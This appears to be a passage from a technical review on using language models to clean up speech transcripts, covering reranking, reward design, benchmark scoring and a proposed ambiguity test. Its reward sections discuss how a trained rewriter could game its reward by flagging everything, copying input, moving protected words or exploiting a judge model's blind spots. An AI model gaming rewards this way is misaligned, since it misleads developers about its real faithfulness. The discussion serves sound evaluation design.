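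*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) tested a language model that used the recogniser's confidence to correct transcripts. The model made between 1.1% and 5.0% of high-confidence transcripts worse, depending on the dataset. It kept "teased" in "cub bear teased his papa", where a model without this guidance wrote "asked".

Confidence scores are less useful for removing disfluencies than for correcting recognition errors, because a recogniser can assign equally high confidence to "um" and "maybe". A rule against editing high-confidence words would keep both. The tool therefore needs one rule for correcting recognition errors and another for removing disfluencies.

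A developer can also have a language model first decide whether a transcript contains an error and edit it only if it finds one, as in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025). This helps only if the model can recognise a correct transcript.

The simplest way to restrict a model's edits is to instruct it. In *OSynth* (2026), a prompt for correcting names and terms in meeting transcripts instructs the model not to insert words and to leave a passage unchanged if it is unsure. The output must have no more words than the input. That rules out an invented "yeah" at the start of a reply, but the model could still change "hair" to "hearing" or delete "not".

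Restricting the rewriter to marked spans makes its changes easier to check. For the message to Laurent, it could return two edits instead of a new sentence:

- delete "um"
- replace "the thirty no twenty five dollars" with "the $25".

Ordinary software then applies the edits and copies everything else, so "not" can't disappear by accident. The app can also reject or undo one edit without losing the other. PARDON, the system that asks speakers to repeat doubtful words, protects the rest of the transcript similarly. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to propose edits like these and scores both the individual edits and the finished text. The model edits written arguments, so the results may not carry over to speech.

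### Using the sound to choose between likely words

Kuang and colleagues developed a way to make an existing speech model rely more on the audio without retraining it. Their method, acoustic reranking, works one token at a time:

1. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token.
2. The method keeps the likeliest token and any others at least 55% as probable.
3. It scores these candidates by how well they match the part of the audio the model is attending to.
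4. It writes the one with the best match.

Suppose each name were a single token, and the model gave "Lauren" a probability of 50% and "Laurent" 35%. "Laurent" is 70% as probable as "Lauren", so the method keeps both names and uses the sound to choose between them. If "Laurent" had only 10%, the method would drop it. When the researchers removed this limit and used the sound to choose from the whole vocabulary, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points, because the model inserted huge numbers of extra words.

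They tested reranking on failures they had collected from four models, which included obeying spoken instructions instead of transcribing them, translating speech when no translation was wanted, and leaving out most of the words. According to an automatic detector, reranking removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of these failures. It barely changed error rates on ordinary speech.

Removing a failure often didn't produce a correct transcript. Of the 3,997 failures the detector counted as removed, 28.8% became faithful text, 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still serious failures. Only about 13% of the 8,800 failures at the start of the tests ended as faithful text. When someone dictates "please translate", an ordinary error is still an improvement, because they at least get a flawed transcript of their own words.

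### Rewarding support from the recording

Reinforcement learning can train the model to rely on sound in this way. The model writes several versions of a transcript, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. A reward based only on matching a reference text can encourage guessing, because a lucky guess scores as well as a correct transcription based on the audio.

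In *Grounded in Sound*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a second score to the text reward, using a separate speech model to rate how well each version fitted the audio. This model stayed fixed during training, so the recogniser couldn't influence how it scored. Compared with training on the text reward alone, inserted words on meeting recordings fell by 28.3% (453 words) with close microphones and 22.3% (1,004 words) with a distant one. However, the recogniser missed slightly more words, with 77 more for close microphones and 320 more for the distant one.

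Xiong and colleagues disclose two flaws in their audio score. If two transcripts fit the audio equally badly per character, the longer one gets a better score. Some texts that the judge can't align with the audio at all could receive the best possible score. The researchers saw no sign that the model exploited either flaw, but it might have with more training.

### What human raters reward

Developers can also train a rewriter on people's preferences. Raters choose between two versions of a text, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the formula

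P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two versions. Suppose 70% of raters prefer "We should leave earlier" to "I think maybe we should leave earlier" because it is more direct. The formula then gives the first version a reward about 0.85 higher, and training on that reward teaches the rewriter to drop the hedges. Raters who see only the finished texts can't know that the speaker said "maybe".

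Researchers often evaluate cleanup in much the same way. In *Generating Human Readable Transcript for Automatic Speech Recognition with Pre-trained Language Model* (2021), three people saw only the finished texts and chose the more readable one. Kumar and colleagues gave raters a reference text but told them, "Do not judge factual correctness or meaning accuracy," though elsewhere they describe the same ratings as covering meaning. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) asked raters to consider meaning and gave them a reference transcript but no audio. These studies used the ratings for evaluation, but such ratings would make a poor training signal for faithfulness.

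Audio lets raters judge details that a reference text may not settle. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024), the reference was "Is that so?", but a rater who heard the clip gave "Is that so!" full marks because the tone supported it. Listening may also change what people value. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that length influenced people's ratings less when they listened to responses than when they read them. That study was about spoken responses, so it is only indirect evidence about transcripts.

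Raters with audio could still choose a smoother text over a more faithful one if they are only asked which is better. Developers should first ask them whether each version changes what the speaker said, then compare readability only among the versions that don't. Even then, a rater may not know whether the speaker meant Lauren or Laurent. The speaker knows, but a dictation app shouldn't treat every sent message as approval, because speakers miss some changes.

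### A proposed reward for faithful editing

The following reward is an untested proposal based on the idea that some words matter more than others. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that gives extra credit for recognising keywords and penalises invented text. This reward reduced errors on difficult recordings.

 *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes a similar reward that scores keywords and gives −1 for hallucinated text. For dictation, the protected words could come from Wang and colleagues' list of things a level 1 tool must not change, with hedges added. A simple version would be

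reward = readability − 5 × (changed negations + changed numbers) − 3 × changed hedges + flag score

Readability runs from 0 to 1. The flag score adds 1 for each justified flag and subtracts 0.5 for each unnecessary one. "Changed" includes both additions and losses. Changes are measured against the speaker's words after any spoken corrections, so dropping an abandoned "thirty" carries no penalty. The weights are only illustrative.

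Suppose someone says "Um, maybe order fifteen chairs, not the red ones", and the recording could also be "fifty".

| Output | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe order 15 chairs, not the red ones. (flag: "15 or 50?") | 0.9 + 1 | 1.9 |
| Maybe order 15 chairs, not the red ones. | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Order 15 chairs, not the red ones. | 1.0 − 3 | −2.0 |
| Maybe order 50 chairs, not the red ones. | 0.9 − 5 | −4.1 |

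To score flags, the developer needs training examples with known ambiguities, such as those made by starting with two meanings.

A model could still earn a high reward without editing well:

- **Flagging everything.** With these weights, a flag pays on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being justified. If over a third of the places the model could flag are truly ambiguous, it gains by flagging them all. Most training examples should therefore be clear.
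- **Copying the transcript.** If cleanup raises readability from 0.3 to 0.9, it gains 0.6 points, while a changed number costs 5. Returning every "um" is then the better strategy whenever the risk of such an error is above 12%.
- **Moving a protected word.** "I'm not asking Sam to cancel" and "I'm asking Sam not to cancel" both contain one "not", so a check that only counts negations would miss the change.
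- **Pleasing the judge.** If a language model scores readability or meaning, the rewriter can learn that model's blind spots.

The last risk is greater when one model does several jobs. Gemma wrote the AgenticASR training data, checked it and judged the test results, so a mistake that Gemma doesn't recognise could pass all three stages. A developer should have a different model check the results and have people compare a sample with the recordings.

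## Testing how a model handles ambiguity

Jiang and colleagues scored their rewriter on AASR-Bench, a benchmark they built. It has 917 recordings, 510 in Chinese and 407 in English, from ten settings such as meetings, customer service and dictated memos. They collected clean sentences from online media and wrote a spoken version of each, adding fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. Of the 917 recordings, 129 are pass-through cases.

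A language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, wrote 6,637 multiple-choice questions about what each finished text should contain, and people checked them. A different model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, judges a system's output by answering each question about it three times, and the majority answer counts.

| Category | What the questions check | Questions | Possible scores | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
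| Content | The text keeps what the speaker said outside any corrections | 3,448 | 1, 0, −1 | 41% |
| Format | Numbers, dates and names have a normal written form | 1,498 | 1, 0, −1 | 18% |
| Filter | Fillers and repetitions are gone | 882 | 2, 0 | 21% |
| Rephrase | The text applies self-corrections and spelling hints | 809 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 19% |

The final score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. The negative marks penalise missing, contradictory or invented information.

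### One item scored by hand

In one item, someone talks about shopping at Aldi. They say "I mean", repeat "cost is", and give the price as "ten dollars no twenty wait wrong, it is thirty dollars". The reference text is "I am keen on shopping at Aldi. Cost is $30 for basic stuff." The item has one question in each category, so the maximum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 points. Under the published rules, four possible outputs would score as follows:

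| How the output gives the price | Content | Format | Filter | Rephrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is $30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost is $10, no, twenty, wait, $30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost is $20 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verbatim transcript of the whole item | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The text with the wrong price, "$20", gets half marks, three times as many as the verbatim transcript, which includes the right price. On the Rephrase question alone, it also scores higher than the untidy version that ends with "$30". It earns a point for removing the speaker's self-correction, even though the speaker rejected the price it gives. Leaving the price out scores −1, although a speaker would probably notice a missing price more easily than a wrong one.

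Here, the untidy text scores higher overall because of the Format question about "$30". A correction without a number may have no second question like this. If someone says "Ask Sam, no, Joey, no, Priya", the same Rephrase rule would give one point to "Ask Joey" and none to a text that keeps all three names.

### What the scores show

The best of the main configurations scored 79.95 overall. It combined the trained rewriter with the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and scored 90.24 for Content but only 65.19 for Format. Replacing the rewriter with one about four times as large raised the overall score to 83.42, with the biggest gain in Format.

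Comparing the trained rewriter with OpenTypeless, an open-source dictation tool running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows how much the overall score depends on the weighting. The comparison used the recogniser Whisper Large. The last column shows how much each category contributed to the gap between the two systems.

| Category | Trained rewriter | Gemini-based tool | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
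| Content | 76.16 | 80.23 | −1.7 |
| Format | 55.87 | 51.58 | +0.8 |
| Filter | 77.75 | 63.10 | +3.1 |
| Rephrase | 63.01 | 36.13 | +5.2 |
| Overall | 70.29 | 62.90 | +7.4 |

The trained rewriter had the best overall score but preserved less of what people said. It gained nearly twice as many points for removing fillers as it lost for preserving less content. Someone dictating a contract might want preserving content to count for more than removing fillers, because a missing condition does more harm than a leftover "um".

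To check the judge, Jiang and colleagues had two experts answer the same questions about the rewriter's texts for 100 of the recordings. Agreement with Gemma was between 0.79 and 0.83 on two measures for which 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but the check has several gaps:

- It included only outputs from the researchers' own rewriter, so Gemma might be less accurate about other systems.
- It left out the pass-through cases, where the danger is an unnecessary change.
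- It excluded English recordings of ten words or fewer, and many dictated messages are that short.
- The experts answered the questions as written. If no question asks about a "maybe", neither the experts nor Gemma can mark its loss.

### The missing ambiguous cases

The benchmark's most serious limitation for this topic is that it can't show what a model does when speech has two possible readings. When selecting the recordings, the researchers checked every pair to make sure that the speech unambiguously matched its clean version. This is sensible when each item has one right answer, but it excludes ambiguous speech.

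AASR-Bench gives no points for flagging an ambiguous sentence. Suppose two rewriters clean up all 917 recordings perfectly, but when a sentence could mean two things, one asks the speaker and the other picks a meaning at random. They would get the same score, and the judge might even treat the question to the speaker as invented text.

Several other benchmarks involve ambiguous speech, but they leave out cases that stay ambiguous, allow only one right answer or set a different task. GSR-PACE, the test of sound-alike words by Wang and colleagues, keeps only items where the context shows which word was meant. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark of call-centre transcripts, sets aside the 45 items that at least two of its three annotators labelled "ambiguous".

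Another group of tests uses sentences that are ambiguous on paper but clear when spoken. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) had an actor record the same words with different stress, as in "I didn't take your book" with the stress on "your" or on "book". Listeners chose the intended meaning from two options 92.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 77.5% of the time. *DEBATE* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 1,001 Mandarin sentences and ten speakers. The best of its three models scored 58.8% on stress, where guessing would give 50%. *SEABED* (2026) also gives credit only for the one intended reading. These tests measure whether a model can use the sound to identify the intended meaning, but not whether it recognises when a recording leaves the meaning unclear.

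*C3* (Ma, Tao and Guo, 2025) includes sentences with more than one meaning, but it tells the model that the meaning is unclear and asks it to explain. A dictation tool gets no such warning. This matters because language models can recognise an ambiguity when asked about it but still rarely ask for clarification, as *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found with written questions.

The closest published scoring method is in *Pardon?* (2026), which asks audio models questions about recordings. When the researchers mask the part that contains the answer, the model should say that part is missing and ask for help. When they mask an unimportant part, asking for help counts as a failure. The scoring therefore penalises both guessing and needless questions. But the uncertainty in this test comes from missing sound, and the model answers questions instead of cleaning up messages.

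### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and its scores are illustrative. It would have five kinds of item:

- **Contrast pairs.** Two recordings differ in one detail, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", "can" and "can't", or which word the speaker stresses.
- **Open items.** The speech has two defensible readings, as in "Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya".
- **Pass-through items.** Some are polished, and others only look untidy, such as "He be working."
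- **Hedged claims.** The text should keep words such as "might" and "probably".
- **Dictated questions and requests.** The tool should write these down without answering them.

Contrast pairs reveal when a model relies on the most likely wording. If each pair receives the lower of its two scores, a model that always writes "15" gets no credit for being right half the time. Stress pairs need a different rule, because keeping "I didn't ask Sam to cancel" is right for both recordings. The model should lose points only if its rewrite conflicts with the stress in the recording.

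A pair can also keep the recording the same and change the context. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) gave speech models the profile of the wrong user. A model trained only with matching profiles wrote the email address from the profile instead of the one in the recording. Adding mismatched profiles to the training reduced this copying to 0.8%. In a dictation test, the speaker could clearly say "Laurent" while the contact list contains only a Lauren.

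Listeners should decide in advance which items are open. Ten people could hear each recording, with the same context as the model, and write down what they think the speaker meant. An item would count as open if at least three people chose each reading, and as clear if at least nine agreed. Under this rule, a sentence on which people are evenly split would count as open about 89% of the time, while one that only 5% of people misread would count as open about 1% of the time.

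#### Three worked items

Listeners agree about the first and third items below but are split on the second.

| Speech | Output | Type of response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Um, order fifteen chairs. | Order 15 chairs. | Right choice | 1 |
| | Order 50 chairs. | Silent wrong choice | −3 |
| | Order 15 chairs. (15 or 50?) | Needless flag | −1 |
| Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya. | Invite Priya. (Is Sam still invited?) | Justified flag | 1 |
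| | Invite Priya. | Silent choice | −1 |
| | Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya. | Keeps the wording | 0 |
| Um, the invoice might be wrong, can you check it? | The invoice might be wrong. Can you check it? | Right choice | 1 |
| | The invoice is wrong. Can you check it? | Silent wrong choice | −3 |
| | Please send me the invoice. | Silent wrong choice | −3 |
| | The invoice might be wrong. Can you check it? ("might be" or "is"?) | Needless flag | −1 |

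A silent choice on an open item scores −1 because the two readings are equally likely, and −1 is the average of 1 for a right guess and −3 for a wrong one. Text that is accurate but still has an "um" scores 0. A flag counts as justified only if it identifies both readings, so a general notice that AI can make mistakes earns no points.

Ambiguous pronouns, such as the "he" in "Chris told Dan he was late", belong with the clear items because the correct cleanup leaves them unchanged.

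#### Why flagging everything doesn't win

The final score is the average of a model's mean score on clear items and its mean score on open items, so a model cannot do well just because most items are clear.

| Strategy | Clear items | Open items | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clear items, flags every open one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never flags | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Flags everything | −1 | 1 | 0 |
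| Flags 30% of items at random | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Flags 70% of open items and 10% of clear ones | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The table assumes that the model gets every unflagged clear item right. If a model flags a share x of items regardless of whether they are ambiguous, it averages 1 − 2x on clear items and 2x − 1 on open ones. These averages cancel out, so a model can raise its score only by flagging open items more often than clear ones. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses a similar balance in training, rewarding a model for covering all valid readings of an ambiguous request but penalising it for extra readings of a clear one.

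A model that copies every word would score about 0.17 if a third of the clear items were pass-through cases, because it would average 0.33 on clear items and 0 on open ones. This small positive score seems fair, since copying avoids wrong guesses but does no cleanup.

Results from phone calls show why needless checks should count against a model. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested voice agents that had to collect details such as names and email addresses. OpenAI's agent checked 66% of the details it had misheard and 50% of those it had heard correctly. Grok checked 94% and 96%, so its checks didn't indicate which details were wrong. If misheard details counted as open items and correct ones as clear, this scoring would give OpenAI's agent 0.16 and Grok −0.02.

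Grok still completed the most calls successfully, partly because it misheard fewer details. Checking everything may also be reasonable when a caller is giving an email address for a database, but it would be too tedious for someone who dictates 50 messages a day.

The test should also include a run whose instructions don't mention flags. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that giving models an "Unknown" option made them decline questions they could answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had a similar effect, so some apparent caution may just be a response to having another option. Instructions also affected accuracy in one comparison by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, where changing only the prompt changed the word error rate on medical dictation by 2.53 percentage points. Developers should therefore publish the prompts with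 the scores.

### Judges that miss errors

Ordinary software can do much of this scoring. It can check whether the text contains "15", "might" or both names, and whether the tool showed a flag. Ray and Barres avoided a judge model by comparing each stored value with the exact right answer. *asr_eval* (2026) describes a notation, such as {one|1}, that lets annotators list several acceptable forms, so harmless differences in format needn't count as errors.

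Checking some answers still takes judgement, such as deciding whether a rewritten sentence keeps a condition. Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives an example in which a person who stutters says "you're a bully" and the speech recogniser writes "your your bullet". BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, still gave the transcript 0.84 out of 1.

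Language models are better judges of meaning, but they can be too lenient about errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on 242 customer-service conversations. The models gave higher marks than people did for reaching the customer's goal after a recognition error and recorded fewer safety events.

The models' scores were close to people's on whether the agent asked for clarification when it needed to, especially in the telecom conversations. The models were unreliable at judging whether a clarification was unnecessary. On this measure, people's scores were 2.1 to 4.3 times the models' scores in telecom conversations, and in one set of retail conversations, one model scored above the human score and the other below it. People also disagreed with each other, and three raters gave another retail set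 scores of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.87. These scores are averages over many conversations, so they may hide further disagreements about individual ones. These disagreements are a good reason to have listeners agree on which flags are unnecessary before the test begins.

Scoring can favour fluent text over faithful text, as when the scoring of GSR-Refine ranked a smoother but less faithful system higher. A developer can test a judge for this bias with pairs in which the smooth text is wrong and the clumsy one is right, such as "We can pay in March" and "We, we can't pay in March". If the judge often prefers the smooth text, its scores for faithfulness aren't usable. The developer should repeat this check in every language the test covers. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark of banking calls, compared its judge with human judgement in five languages.

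### Real voices

About 84% of the recordings in AASR-Bench use a synthetic voice. Jiang and colleagues recorded the rest themselves because the speech generator couldn't reliably express complex explanations and self-corrections. An ambiguity test would depend on this kind of speech. If a synthetic voice stresses the wrong word, the answer key is wrong and a model that detects the stress correctly loses points.

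Yosha and colleagues generated about 17,000 synthetic clips to train a model and found that stress was often misplaced or missing. Their automatic check confirmed only about 4,500 of the clips. Synthetic speech may be good enough for dictated questions or simple pass-through items, but human speakers should record the stress pairs and self-corrections.

Recordings by people can be unrealistic too. An actor told to stress "Sam" will probably do it more clearly than someone dictating an email on a train. A better source would be real dictation from volunteers who confirm what they meant straight afterwards.

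### Results by speaker and by stakes

A single score can hide large differences between speakers. In *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) had people from 54 countries read the same short answers in English. Word error rates were roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers. The gap wasn't just due to recordings that were hard to understand, because Whisper made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that language tutors judged acceptable, and the other models did worse on this measure. The tutors judged recordings from only two speakers, so the exact figure could easily change.

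A tool could compensate by flagging more doubts for speakers it often mishears, but current voice agents don't seem to do this. In the phone-call tests by Ray and Barres, each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with its worst caller voice than with its best. None of the agents checked more often with the voice it handled worst. The caller voices were synthetic, and most of the differences between individual voices could have been due to chance.

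Tests should also report results for each dialect separately. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 rated their model's translations into Mandarin at 4.03 out of 5 for Shanghainese but only 3.36 for Cantonese. An average across dialects would be a poor guide to what a Cantonese speaker should expect.

Tests should also score different skills separately. *RoughCut-Bench* (2026) tests models on cutting unwanted speech from videos, and the model that was best at removing fillers was the worst at judging which longer passages to cut. A good score for deleting fillers like "um" is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle words like "maybe" well.

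The stakes of an error should affect the results too. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, expects an agent to clarify an ambiguous request before it does something irreversible, but not before a simple lookup. A dictation test could similarly separate errors in doses, payments and negations from errors in casual wording. For each dialect and level of stakes, developers should publish three rates:

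- silent errors per 100 clear items
- needless flags per 100 clear items
- missed doubts per 100 open items.

Each group needs enough items to estimate these rates precisely. If a model makes five silent errors in 50 recordings of one dialect, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. With 500 recordings and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%.
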